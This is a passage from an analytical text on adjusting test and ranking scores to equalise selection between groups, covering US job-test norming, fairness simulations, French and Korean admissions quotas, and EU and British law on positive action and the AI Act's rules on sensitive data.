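Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile account by a newspaper editor, says a handout told applicants that a score of 50 meant they had beaten 49% of test-takers nationwide. For a black applicant, it meant beating about half of the black workers in the Service's samples. The National Academies' committee called the practice deceptive. Employers received an explanation of the method, but not the conversion tables or any indication of whose scores had gone up. They could easily assume that two people who each scored 70 had done equally well on the test and would do equally well in the job.

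As a remedy, the committee proposed reporting both the applicant's within-group percentile, with the group named, and the chance that the applicant would be an above-average worker, calculated from the unadjusted score. At a validity of 0.3, that chance is 38% for someone at the 16th percentile of all applicants and 62% for someone at the 84th, so reporting it would also discourage employers from reading too much into large differences in scores. Disclosure answers the charge of deception, but it would also have shown every employer how large the preference was.

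### Which groups, and which members?

Asian and white applicants shared a score-conversion table, while Native Americans had a separate one based on particularly weak data. Applicants stated their own group, and the committee predicted that some would claim minority status at the employment office and drop the claim at work. According to Reason, Larry Holman, a laid-off supervisor, lost a chance at a job in Virginia because of his low converted scores. He had a little Native American ancestry and could have registered as Native American.

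As the committee stressed, imperfect prediction harms capable people with low scores whatever their race. The derivation works for any group with a lower average, such as people who went to bad schools, so it doesn't justify adjusting scores by race but not by schooling. The committee justified choosing racial groups by citing the history of discrimination, which is a moral reason.

Gottfredson added that the adjustment raised every black and Hispanic applicant's score but mainly benefited those who already scored fairly high, because offices referred the highest scorers first. She is right that it would do little for a capable person with a very low score. But many of the capable people rejected because of their test scores are only just below the cut-off, and the adjustment does help them.

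The committee suggested referring everyone who qualified under either ranking, so that white applicants would not lose their places. In its example, an employer with two vacancies asks to see four people. The top four are three white applicants and one black applicant by raw score, and one white applicant and three black applicants by within-group score. Under the combined rule, the employer sees all six. Nobody loses a referral, but there are still only two jobs, so the employer has to make the choice that the scores previously determined.

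### The end of the practice

In 1990 a government whistle-blower gave the conversion tables to a Richmond newspaper. The Department of Labor proposed suspending the test for about two years and received 1,523 comments, many of them from employers, unions and testing organisations that wanted to keep it. Meanwhile, according to Gottfredson, EEOC staff had begun threatening to sue large companies that did not adjust their scores, and the committee's idea of fairness had entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When this became public, the sponsors of the next bill were already struggling to deny that it would lead to quotas, and they agreed to outlaw score adjustment. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

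## Who gains and who loses when scores are repaired?

Score repair changes the result only for people near the cut-off. In the example of 500 men and 500 women, full repair gives 31 of the 100 places to different people, and the average raw score of those selected falls by about 1.3 points. But the men who lose places scored about 4 points more on average than the women who replace them. Studies usually report the fall in the overall average, which makes the effect on the people who lose places look smaller than it is.

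Most of the evidence on score repair comes from simulations, in which researchers repair a set of scores and see who would be selected. Unlike simulations, studies of policies in use show how real applicants respond and what happens to them later, but most of these studies concern quotas and special admission tracks.

### Six simulated groups

Zehlike and colleagues invented 100,000 people and divided them by sex and ethnicity into six equal-sized groups, three of which had lower scores. They moved everyone's scores towards the middle distribution, with θ at 0, 0.5 and 1. They then calculated how many people an employer would have to select before a group's share of those selected reached 80% of its share of the population.

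| Group | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least disadvantaged of the three | 53,000 | 46,000 | 5,000 |
| Next | 64,000 | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| Most disadvantaged | 95,000 | 93,000 | 91,000 |

Half repair made little difference to any of the three groups. Full repair helped the least disadvantaged group a great deal but barely helped the most disadvantaged one. In theory, full repair should give every group about a sixth of the places at any cut-off. The researchers say their program loses precision because it only approximates the continuous mathematics. Whatever the cause, an employer who ran this program and assumed it had equalised the groups would have been badly wrong about the group that needed the most help.

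They measured the loss from repair by comparing each repaired ranking with the raw one, giving more weight to the top places. The loss was at most 3.9% with half repair and 10.1% with full repair. Like their theorem, this measure treats the raw scores as correct. It also makes large changes look small. For example, replacing a list of people who all scored 80 with a list of people who all scored 72 would count as a loss of only 10%.

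### Law students

The second test used the admission test scores of 21,792 American law students, of whom slightly under 6% were black. If a law school took the top 500 by raw score, black students would get less than a fifth of their proportional share, or at most about six places. Full repair brought them close to their proportional share of nearly 30 places. The loss on the same measure was never more than 1.2%, probably because white students made up 84% of the data. The middle distribution was therefore close to theirs, and repair reassigned few places.

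However, the result depended on class size. Black students had at least 80% of their proportional share in the top 100, fell below that level, and rose above it again between the top 400 and the top 600. They stayed above it only from the top 7,600 onwards. Even with θ at 0, the program replaced about 28% of the top 600.

Ties probably contributed to this. The program sorted scores into one-point bands, and the scores ran only from 11 to 48, so each band held more than 570 students on average. Some people near the cut-off would have gained or lost a place because of how the program handled ties. Everyone in the data was already a law student, so the test shows how repair reorders a list but provides little evidence about the applicants whom law schools had rejected.

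Adjusting a model's inputs may achieve less than repairing its final scores. In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth and colleagues (2021) studied automated video interviews and standardised the features separately for men and women. This improved impact ratios only marginally, possibly because the method, like Feldman and colleagues' repair, misses relationships between features.

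### Equal admission rates for twelve groups

Mathioudakis, Barnabo and colleagues (2020), in *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, simulated university admissions with real scores from 2017. They divided 75,000 students into twelve groups by family income, type of school and how developed their home region was. On a scale up to 850, the most privileged group's average score was over 60 points higher than the least privileged group's.

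Their method balances the total score of those admitted against differences in admission rates between groups. If it gives equal rates enough weight, it admits the same top fraction of every group. Full repair with twelve groups would select the same people, so the results apply directly to repair.

When all the students competed for one programme that admitted 5% of them, admitting each group at the same rate lowered the average score of those admitted by about 10 points. The fall was smaller, about 2.5 points, when the programme admitted half of them, because the groups differ most among the highest scorers. The researchers also simulated eight actual programmes, including four highly selective medical schools. Removing most of the difference in admission rates there lowered the average score by one or two points.

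Mathioudakis and colleagues argue that a difference of one or two points can be worth less than one exam question, and so should have no noticeable effect on grades or graduation. That is reasonable for the class as a whole. But if a tenth of the places go to different applicants and the class average falls by 2 points, the new entrants scored 20 points lower on average than the applicants they replaced.

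Within individual programmes, most groups' admission rates hardly changed. The main losers were students from the most privileged groups, and the main winners were students from the most disadvantaged ones. The losses were small partly because some disadvantaged groups had almost no applicants to these programmes, and the method ignored any group with fewer than three applicants. The data also left out about 45,000 applicants who had not got into any programme. Equalising rates among everyone who applied could cause larger losses.

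### Scholarship quotas in France

France has had a broadly similar policy since 2018. School leavers apply to higher education through a national platform, Parcoursup, and each programme ranks its applicants. An algorithm then moves up students who hold a means-tested school scholarship until they make up a minimum share at every point in the list. If the quota is 25% and the highest-ranked scholarship holder is third, she moves to first place and the two students above her each drop one place. Scholarship holders can only rise, whereas LinkedIn's DetGreedy also sets a maximum for each group.

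Since 2019, the quota for most programmes has been the percentage of scholarship holders among their applicants plus two points, with a minimum of 5%. Programmes that attract few poor applicants therefore have low quotas. The quota applies to offers, so a programme can meet it even if every scholarship holder declines.

*Quotas for scholarship recipients* (Gleyo, 2025) compared scholarship holders with similar students who had no scholarship, before and after the change. Scholarship holders in the general track, the most academic of the three tracks in French upper secondary education, entered slightly more prestigious programmes, as measured by the exam results of the students who enrolled in them. The gain grew from 0.04 standard deviations in 2018 to about 0.13 in 2020. These figures are averages over all scholarship holders in that track, including the many whose place did not change.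 Gleyo found no such gain in the technological and vocational tracks, and no lasting increase in the share of scholarship holders who got a place somewhere. Scholarship holders also did not apply to more ambitious programmes or get better exam results.

In at least one case, the quotas seem to have done more than correct unfair rankings. In 2017, applicants with scholarships were 4.9 percentage points less likely than others to rank high enough for an offer from the preparatory classes that lead to France's elite schools, but there was no significant difference among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds. By 2020, scholarship holders were 7.1 points more likely to rank high enough than similar applicants without scholarships. For two-year vocational programmes, scholarship holders were 2 points less likely to rank high enough than similar applicants in 2017, so some of the help there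 may have been a correction. The comparison used overall grades and left out motivation letters, so neither conclusion is certain.

Gleyo simulated the quotas on applications from 2016, when students still ranked their choices in advance. About 5,200 scholarship holders, or 7.5% of those in the simulation, moved to programmes that were on average 7.7 points more prestigious on a 100-point scale. The quotas didn't give a place to anyone who would otherwise have had none. Without the extra two points in the quota, only about 3,000 students would have moved.

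The study did not follow the students who dropped down the lists. In 2020, about four times as many applicants lacked scholarships as had them, so the average loss was probably much smaller than the average gain. Some of the displaced students were also in the comparison group, so the estimated gains may be slightly too large.

### Which members of a group gain?

Gottfredson objected that the American job-test adjustment mainly helped people who already scored fairly high. The same objection applies to any method that preserves the ranking within a group. If richer members of the group tend to score higher, they will get more of the places.

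The French results partly fit this pattern. The gain went to students in the academic track. Within that track, it was largest, at 3.5 to 4 points on the 100-point scale, for those who would otherwise have entered programmes of middling prestige for scholarship holders. Students who would have entered the least selective programmes gained little or nothing, but so did those already getting into the most selective ones.

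Some of the poorest students could not benefit because parents had to apply for the scholarship during these years, and some had not. Only about 60% to 70% of students who reported family incomes in the lowest two-fifths held one, though most of the others were probably eligible. A poor student whose parents had not applied could lose a place to a scholarship holder who was no poorer.

Who gains from a repair also depends on how the groups are defined. In the data with twelve groups, coming from a less developed region made little difference to the scores of students from rich families, but it lowered the scores of students from poor families by about 10 points. If a university repaired scores by region alone, rich students from those regions would have their scores raised for a disadvantage that those scores do not show. Repairing scores by combinations of characteristics, such as region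 and family wealth, would avoid this.

Something similar may have happened in South Korea, where Seoul National University has an admissions track meant to increase geographical diversity. Lee (2025), in *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions*, reports that the share of its entrants from schools in the Seoul metropolitan area rose from 51.6% in 2020 to 61.5% in 2024. Families can also change their behaviour to qualify. Texas guarantees university places to the top students at each high school, and one study that Gleyo cites found that some strong students moved to less competitive schools for this reason.

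### How the new entrants perform

The most useful comparison would be between the people selected because of a repair and the people they displace. Comparing everyone in the protected group with everyone else does not show who gains and who loses, because many members of the protected group would have been selected anyway.

Much of the evidence is of this less useful kind. In their earlier paper on Chilean admissions, Mathioudakis and colleagues cite Wightman's research on nearly 25,000 American law students. Students of colour had much lower admission test scores than white students, but the difference in bar exam pass rates was too small to justify the large gap in admission rates. In Seoul, students from the regional track graduated with slightly higher average grades than regular entrants, 3.67 compared with 3.61. These averages exclude students who dropped out, and more than half of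 the students on the regional track came from the capital's schools.

Studies that follow a change in policy come closer to showing who gains and who loses. Gleyo reviews research from several countries and finds that recent work mostly contradicts a common criticism of affirmative action, that the students it admits do worse than they would have at less demanding universities. When American states banned affirmative action, students from under-represented minorities went on to get less education and do worse in the labour market. Research in Brazil and India found that the students admitted under quotas gained income.

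The evidence on displaced students is more mixed. In California, the benefits to minority students exceeded the losses to others. In Brazil, the policy had no effect on overall efficiency. Among Indian engineering students, the losses of those displaced largely offset the gains of those admitted. In France, students who lost a lottery for their first-choice programme had more difficulty at university, which suggests that students benefit from a place in a preferred programme and are harmed by losing it.

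None of these policies was a score repair. But full repair selects the same people as a proportional quota, so there is no obvious reason why those people would perform differently afterwards. Applying findings about universities to employers is a bigger difficulty, because a university can teach students who arrive less well prepared, while an employer may need someone who can do the job immediately.

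### When selection changes later scores

Being selected can also change a person's next score. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. If repaying adds 10 points and defaulting takes away 30, a borrower with a 70% chance of repaying loses 2 points on average by getting the loan. If a lender equalises approval rates by approving many such borrowers from the protected group, the group's average score could fall. Someone who gains a loan through score repair may therefore end up worse off.

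Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, cite earlier research showing that repeatedly enforcing equal selection rates can widen gaps in this way. They instead limit the difference between the groups' average scores after each decision. Their "price of fairness" is the share of profit that a lender gives up to stay within the limit:

1 − (highest profit within the limit ÷ highest profit without it).

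In the worst case over all possible populations, a strict limit can cost the lender nearly all its profit if there is only one round of lending. This has been proved possible even when the two groups' scores are almost identical. For example, if nobody in the lower-scoring group is a good risk, the lender may have to refuse good borrowers in the other group, because repaying would raise their scores and widen the gap. This is levelling down, and it costs the lender profit as well as denying those borrowers loans.

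Over many rounds of lending, the cost to the lender can fall almost to zero. The lender approves everyone whose score it expects to rise, including some people it expects to lose money on at first. As they repay, their scores climb towards the maximum and they become profitable. In a simulation with a million invented people and 100 rounds, this policy reduced the gap between the groups and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximised immediate profit.

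The proofs rely on favourable assumptions. In one version, people whom the lender approves hardly ever default. The lender also never approves anyone whose score it expects to fall, so the people with the worst prospects get no loans however long the process lasts. The model does not limit how many people can be approved, so it fits lending better than hiring. Jabbari and Wang do not test score repair, but their results are a reason to judge a lender's policy by what happens to borrowers after approval as well as by how many it approves.

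### Extra places

An organisation can avoid displacing anyone by adding places. Lee proposes that universities admit their usual number by raw score and then apply a bonus to the remaining applicants from the poorer half of the population. Anyone whose adjusted score reaches the raw score of the last regular entrant gets an extra place. The bonus is

α(0.5 − S),

where S is the student's position in the national distribution of family background, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest. The university chooses α, and the largest possible bonus is half of it.

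Lee tested this on the mathematics scores of 6,377 South Korean 15-year-olds who took the international PISA test in 2022. The top tenth, 638 students, got regular places. Setting α to 5 added four students, setting it to 10 added six, and setting it to 15 added nine. With the largest bonus, seven of the nine came from the poorest quarter. Students from the richer half could not get an extra place, because the formula gives them no bonus.

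Lee says the method preserves merit because everyone passes the same threshold. But the extra students pass it only after their scores are raised, by up to about 7 points in this test. They are as able as the last regular entrant only if their background lowered their scores by at least that much, which the simulation does not check.

The number of extra places is small because the bonuses are small. Equalising selection rates by adding places would be far more expensive. In the 500-and-500 example, an employer who kept all 81 men would need 62 extra places for women. A university might find money for nine more students, but few employers could hire 62 more people than they need. Even when nobody is displaced, taxpayers or the university have to pay for the extra places. But if the nine students would otherwise have gone to another university, they leave nine places there for others.

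### Correcting for repeated tests

Sometimes part of the gap has a known cause that a university can correct directly. Many American universities combine an applicant's best section scores from different attempts at the SAT, a practice called superscoring. This favours people who can afford to retake the test, because each attempt is another chance at a lucky score. Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026) simulated 10,000 applicants in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, using figures based on the 2025 SAT. Under superscoring, 95% of the richest fifth took the test twice, compared with 47% of the poorest fifth.

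Ling and colleagues compared superscoring with three corrections. The first deducts points according to the number of attempts. The second uses a weighted average of a student's best and worst attempts. The third deducts a different amount for each wealth group, so that applicants who are truly among the most able 5% have similar chances of admission whatever their wealth. The percentages they report correspond to the following numbers of students.

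| Scoring method | Able students admitted from the poorest fifth (of 25) | Able students admitted from the richest fifth (of 232) | All able students admitted (of 500) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superscoring | 6 | 212 | 424 |
| Deduction for attempts | 12 | 210 | 430 |
| Average of best and worst | 9 | 219 | 442 |
| Deduction by wealth group | 21 | 197 | 431 |

The deduction by wealth group is the closest to score repair, although it equalises able students' chances rather than overall selection rates. It admits 15 more able students from the poorest fifth than superscoring does, and 15 fewer from the richest. The total number of able students admitted rises slightly, so in this simulation a preference by group does not make the class less able than under superscoring. But averaging the best and worst attempts, which treats everyone alike, produces the most able class. Averaging still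 rejects 16 of the 25 able students from the poorest fifth, because poorer students also have less time and money to prepare for their first attempt.

The researchers knew each simulated student's true ability and could set the deductions in the third correction accordingly. But a real university that wanted to use this correction would have only the scores and whatever it later learned about the students it admitted.

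## When is score repair lawful in the European Union and Britain?

An employer in the European Union has the strongest legal case for repairing scores when it can show that the raw scores underrated the protected group. If the raw scores were accurate, the repair is positive action, which the European Court of Justice strictly limits. The employer may prefer a woman only to a man who is about as well qualified, and only if somebody has considered both as individuals. British employers also must not have a policy of favouring a group. The leading judgments concern rules that people applied by hand, so applying those judgments to a formula involves some guesswork.

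Under Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, equal treatment does not prevent a member state from giving the under-represented sex "specific advantages" at work. These must be meant to make it easier for that sex to pursue an occupation, or to prevent or compensate for career disadvantages. Several directives, which are EU laws that each country has to put into its own law, also permit positive action for sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. None of these provisions requires positive action, and they are addressed to governments, so a firm has to check what its own country allows.

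### Four cases about preferring women

The European Court of Justice's *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995) concerned a job as a section manager in Bremen's parks department. Bremen's law gave equally qualified women priority wherever women made up less than half the staff in a pay bracket. Management wanted to promote Kalanke, but a conciliation board decided that he and a colleague, Heike Glissmann, were equally qualified, so she should get the job. The court held that this was sex discrimination. The exception for measures promoting equal opportunity did not cover "absolute and unconditional priority", even in a tie. The court also objected that the law aimed directly at equal numbers of men and women at every level, a result that should come from equal opportunity.

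Two years later, in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997), the European Court of Justice accepted a law that differed from Bremen's mainly by one clause. A teacher had lost a promotion to an equally qualified woman. His state's law gave women priority in a tie unless reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The court reasoned that equally qualified men and women do not have equal chances, because employers tend to promote the man, partly from fear that a woman will interrupt her career. A preference could offset this if every man was guaranteed an objective assessment that took account of his individual circumstances and could reverse the result. The reasons for reversing it also had to avoid discriminating against women. That last condition would presumably stop an employer from choosing the man in every tie because he was his family's breadwinner,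 a traditional criterion that the state said put women at a disadvantage.

In Hesse, 46 members of the state parliament challenged a law that set binding targets for appointing and promoting women in the public service. In *Georg Badeck and Others* (2000), the European Court of Justice upheld the law's preference for equally qualified women because it was not automatic. The court's press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-158/97* (2000), gives priority for seriously disabled people and ending a long period of unemployment as examples of reasons that could override the preference. The court also allowed Hesse to reserve at least half the training places in some occupations for women, and to guarantee interviews to women who met the requirements.

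The fourth case, the European Court of Justice's *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000), tested a preference for a less-qualified candidate. The University of Göteborg was filling one of 30 Swedish professorships created to increase the number of women professors. The selection board put Leif Anderson first on scientific merit. When it also took sex into account, it put a woman ahead of him, but she withdrew. The university's head then appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist, whom the board had ranked third, although most board members thought the gap between her and Anderson was considerable.

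Swedish rules required the university to prefer a sufficiently qualified woman unless the difference in merit was so great that choosing her would breach "objectivity". The court held that nobody could tell how large a difference this allowed, so the choice ultimately depended on sex. The rules also did not provide for an assessment of each candidate's personal situation. The court called the method disproportionate, even when limited to a fixed number of posts. But it allowed a preference between candidates of "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits", provided that someone assessed them individually.

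### Applying the cases to a repair

Under these judgments, an employer may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only if the competing candidates are about equally qualified, an individual assessment can reverse the result, and the measure is proportionate to its aim. The table applies the first two conditions to the earlier examples, assuming that the raw scores are accurate and women are under-represented.

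| Method | Are the people who change places about equally qualified? | Can an individual assessment reverse the result? | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full repair | Not reliably; a woman can overtake a man up to 8 points ahead | No | Unlawful |
| Half repair | Not reliably; she can overtake a man up to 4 points ahead | No | Unlawful |
| Band of 0.05, always preferring the woman | Possibly | No | Unlawful |
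| Band of 0.05, with an individual assessment | Possibly | Yes | Lawful if the difference is small enough and the measure is proportionate |

Full repair resembles the Swedish rule, except that the formula sets exactly how large a difference in qualifications it will override. This removes the vagueness the court objected to, but the employer would still automatically choose less-qualified women.

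Partial repair might meet the condition on qualifications if θ is low enough. If a court accepted that people within 2 points of each other on this test had substantially equivalent merits, the employer could set θ at 0.25, which adds 2 points to each woman's score. It would then hire about 75 men and 25 women, compared with 81 and 19 on raw scores. It would still need to assess individuals. If the groups' scores had different spreads, the employer would also have to check the largest difference that the repair could override.

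The band comes closest to what the court has allowed. In the earlier example, a woman scored 0.90 and a man 0.92. If an applicant's score typically changes by 0.04 when she records the same video interview twice, a difference of 0.02 is very weak evidence of who is better. If it changes by only 0.002, the employer would struggle to call the two equivalent. A band of 0.05 has no special legal status, so the employer needs evidence about the accuracy of its scores. Always preferring the woman within the band would also repeat the mistake in *Kalanke*, however narrow the band was.

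The court has accepted a Hesse rule that required women's share of certain temporary academic posts to be at least their share of graduates in the subject. An employer might defend full repair by comparing it to this rule, since full repair selects the same people as a proportional quota. But it would be risky to treat the Hesse rule as permission to choose someone with lower qualifications. In *Abrahamsson*, the court distinguished the Swedish rules from those in the three earlier cases because the Swedish rules let a university do that. The Hesse rule also used women's share of graduates, whereas full repair uses their share of applicants.

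### When the repair corrects an error

If a test understates women's ability, a woman and a man who swap places after score repair may be equally qualified even though their raw scores differ. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike, 2020) argues that an employer must generally be free to change a procedure, including its raw scores, if using it unchanged would cause unlawful discrimination. Otherwise the limits on positive action would force the employer to break the ban on discrimination. The Dutch equality body reasoned similarly when it told the dating app Breeze to remove a disadvantage from its algorithm.

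The argument is convincing, but it covers only the part of a repair that removes bias. In the earlier example, bias accounts for 5 of the 8 points. The other 3 would have to meet the conditions for positive action.

Whether the original gap is unlawful also depends on its cause. Hacker and colleagues expect employers to find it hard to justify a gap caused by biased training data or a badly chosen target, because employers should bear reasonable costs to avoid such faults. A gap that reflects a real difference relevant to the job is easier to justify. So an employer that wants to defend a repair as a correction should keep the evidence it used to estimate the bias and be able to explain why it added 5 points and not 8.

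Choosing θ by selection rates alone would be a mistake. Zehlike and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker could set θ so that the result meets the four-fifths rule, which they say is gaining influence in EU law. Meeting the rule makes it harder for a rejected woman to show indirect discrimination, but it is no defence to a rejected man's claim of direct discrimination.

He might have trouble proving it, though. Hacker and colleagues note that discrimination law generally gives applicants no right to see the data or the model merely because they suspect discrimination. A woman who thinks the raw scores are biased has the same problem. Data protection law helps somewhat by giving people access to their own data and letting regulators audit algorithms, but regulators often lack the staff and expertise to do so.

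### Sex in insurance prices

The court's 2011 judgment in *Test-Achats* concerned a different use of group membership. An EU directive let countries allow insurers to charge men and women different prices when accurate statistics showed that sex affected the risk. The court held that this exception conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment because it had no time limit, and struck it out with effect from 21 December 2012.

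Under *Test-Achats*, an insurer cannot charge a woman more because she belongs to a group that makes more claims, even if its statistics are accurate. The ruling therefore weakens one defence of using group membership, that it improves predictions.

The judgment does not settle whether an insurer could use sex to remove a difference in average prices between men and women. Suppose an insurer ignores sex but prices by mileage and type of car, and men pay more on average. If it repaired the prices by sex, a man and a woman with the same mileage and car would pay different amounts because of their sex, which the directive forbids. The insurer would have to rely on the directive's separate permission for positive action and explain why men's higher average price was a disadvantage that needed compensation.

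A lender faces a similar problem even if its score repair doesn't cause any man to lose a loan. If it rejects a man with a raw score of 65 and approves a woman with the same raw score, he can complain of direct discrimination without showing that she took his place.

### Before or after the ranking

Lawyers distinguish between designing a selection procedure and changing the results for people the employer has already ranked. According to Hacker and colleagues, EU law is more lenient before the first ranking, as in *Badeck*, than after it, as in *Marschall*. This favours methods that change the training data or the model. Score repair comes after the model has scored people, so it looks more like re-ranking.

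In *Badeck*, the European Court of Justice accepted criteria that in practice favoured women but could also benefit men. For example, Hesse could count experience from looking after children where it was relevant to the job, and could refuse to mark people down for part-time work or family leave. An employer that stops its model from penalising career breaks does much the same thing. The court later added in *Abrahamsson* that such criteria must be transparent and open to review.

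But *Badeck* does not establish that every early-stage measure is lawful. The passages that Hacker and colleagues cite for the lenient rule concern training places and interviews. A training place is not a job, and the court noted that men could get similar training in the private sector. A model that an employer trains to favour women may decide who gets the job as directly as a repaired score. It would be odd if the employer could lawfully select 50 men and 50 women by adding a penalty when training the model, but broke the law by selecting the same 100 people by repairing the scores.

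Hacker and colleagues also doubt that the distinction is justified, because a repair has a precisely defined result, while changes to the data or the model can overshoot and leave the non-protected group worse off. This is a good reason not to prefer early intervention automatically. But changing a bad criterion early can correct mistakes within a group, which a repair cannot do. It is better to ask whether the change makes the procedure more accurate for everyone or only moves one group up.

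The stage at which an employer uses repaired scores still matters. Suppose it uses them only to decide whom to interview, and returns to the original evidence when it chooses whom to hire. If it invites extra women without withdrawing any man's invitation, this is close to the interview guarantee in *Badeck*. If it has only 100 interview slots, the repair takes 31 of them from men, and the comparison is much weaker.

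### Can human review make a repair lawful?

Hacker and colleagues propose an "attenuated Marschall standard", which would allow algorithmic positive action at any stage, provided that people meaningfully reviewed the results. Reviewers would not have to check every case and could concentrate on cases with a particular legal interest, such as that of a single parent who would suffer unusual hardship from losing a place. The proposal is meant to keep the individual assessment that the court requires without making an organisation examine thousands of files by hand.

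The review could become a formality, an objection the French and British governments raised in *Marschall*. They argued that an exception for special cases has no effect in a normal case, where the woman is still chosen because of her sex, and that its wording was too vague for anyone to predict when it would apply. The court still accepted the exception, but left the German court to examine how the state had applied it.

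An algorithm makes the objection stronger. A reviewer who sees only a repaired score has nothing to compare it with, and test scores mostly leave out the personal circumstances that matter in EU law. The reviewer would need the raw score, the size of the adjustment, a way for applicants to explain their situation, and the authority to reverse the result. If an employer had reviewed hundreds of cases and never reversed one, a court might reasonably doubt that the review was genuine.

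In the example, full repair changes the result for only 62 of the 1,000 applicants, and an employer that can recruit 100 people can probably afford to read 62 files with some care. A bank that repairs a million credit scores might have tens of thousands of changed results and would need the more selective review that Hacker and colleagues describe.

Even a careful review solves only one of the two problems in *Abrahamsson*. It can provide an individual assessment, but it cannot make a woman with an accurate score of 65 as well qualified as a man with 72. If the reviewer finds that her score left out relevant experience, she may be equally qualified. If not, approving the repair means preferring a less-qualified person, which the court did not allow. The proposal would therefore require a change in the law as well as better procedures, unless the employer used it only for candidates who were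 already close in qualifications.

### The AI Act and sensitive data

An employer cannot find or repair a score gap between ethnic groups without information about applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may use only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so an employer that repairs scores by sex needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

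*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Previously, the Act let only the developers of high-risk systems ("providers") use special-category data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems and models. These newly covered organisations may use the data only if the bias is likely to harm people's health or safety, damage their fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination.

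The use of the data must be "strictly necessary". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the European Commission had proposed a test of mere necessity and that the Council and the Parliament raised it. The organisation must also meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data, protects it and controls who sees it.
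- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Article 4a is an exception to data protection rules. It authorises only the use of data and does not change the law on direct discrimination or positive action. An employer might argue that the article's mention of "correction" includes raising a group's scores. But an employer could comply with every condition on handling ethnic data and still discriminate unlawfully by adding points to some applicants' scores.

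The conditions also suit a one-off correction better than a continuing repair. An employer could use ethnic data to discover that a question is biased, remove the question and delete the data. An employer that repairs scores by ethnicity needs to know the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the repair is in use. It might argue that it corrects the bias separately for each applicant and then deletes the information, but it would have to show that no less intrusive method would work.

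Zehlike and colleagues imagine an impartial agent, such as a regulator, that repairs the scores and passes them to the decision-maker. The ban on sharing also complicates this arrangement, because an employer that relied on Article 4a to collect applicants' ethnicity could not simply send those data to the agent.

The article does not oblige the newly covered organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have separate duties to examine their data for bias and address it. For systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, the European Union postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Providers preparing for these duties can already use the permission.

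### Sections 158 and 159 in Britain

Britain's *Equality Act 2010* has two main provisions on positive action. Section 158, the general one, lets an organisation take proportionate action to help people who share a protected characteristic. The organisation must reasonably think that these people suffer a disadvantage connected to the characteristic, have different needs or have unusually low participation in an activity. Examples in official guidance include mentoring, bursaries and reserved places on training courses.

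Section 159 covers recruitment and promotion, and it adds the conditions described earlier: the candidates must be equally qualified, the employer must not have a policy of favouring the group, and the preference must be proportionate. These conditions also apply before a job offer. In one government example, an accountancy firm has several candidates tied for the twentieth place on a shortlist, and it may give the place to someone from an under-represented ethnic minority.

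A score repair that favours one group would fail the policy condition almost by definition, because it applies the same adjustment to every member of the group. British law is stricter here than the EU cases. The law in *Marschall* was a standing rule that gave women priority in a tie, and it was upheld because it allowed exceptions for individual men. The British Act lets an employer have a policy of being prepared to use a tie-break where appropriate, but not a policy of routinely favouring one group.

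Section 159 concerns work, so it does not cover university admissions or lending. Universities and lenders may have more freedom under section 158, which does not require a tie. In *R (Z) v Hackney* (2020), the Supreme Court relied partly on section 158 to uphold a housing charity's policy of letting its homes to Orthodox Jews, a community with particular difficulty in finding suitable housing. A university that repaired admission scores would have to show that its own measure was proportionate, including its effect on the applicants who lost places.

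If the repair only corrects the test, the employer should not need either section. It would argue that a man and a woman with the same raw score are not in the same position, because the test understated only the woman's ability. British law compares people whose circumstances are not materially different, which gives the argument some support. But an employer that could not prove the test was biased would be at serious risk of liability for discrimination, whatever its motive.

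### When 127 candidates were "equal"

*Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police*, which an employment tribunal in Liverpool decided in 2019, shows how a broad tie can fail. The police force interviewed 182 applicants for constable posts, and 127 passed. It treated all 127 as equally qualified, although the interviewers had recorded how well each person met the criteria. The force first chose candidates who were women, from ethnic minorities, LGBT or disabled. It then chose its existing staff, and filled the remaining places by assessment-centre score.

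Furlong, a white heterosexual man without a disability, passed the interview but did not get one of the 85 places in the next intakes. A paralegal working for his solicitors turned the interviewers' records into scores and calculated that 56 of the places would have gone to others before him. The tribunal did not consider the scoring completely reliable, but it agreed that he would probably have got a job if the force had used the evidence it had collected.

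The tribunal accepted that the force had good reason to think these groups were under-represented, and it praised the aim of making the force more diverse. But it found that 127 people could not plausibly be equally qualified, and that the force had set an artificially low threshold. The force had also undermined its claim that the candidates were equally qualified by ranking the last of them by score. The tribunal found that the preference amounted to a policy. It also found the preference disproportionate, because earlier measures were beginning to work and the force had neither assessed them properly nor tried the new method on a smaller scale first.

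Score repair avoids one of the force's mistakes because it keeps the differences between members of the same group. But it can move a woman above a man without any check that she is as qualified as he is.

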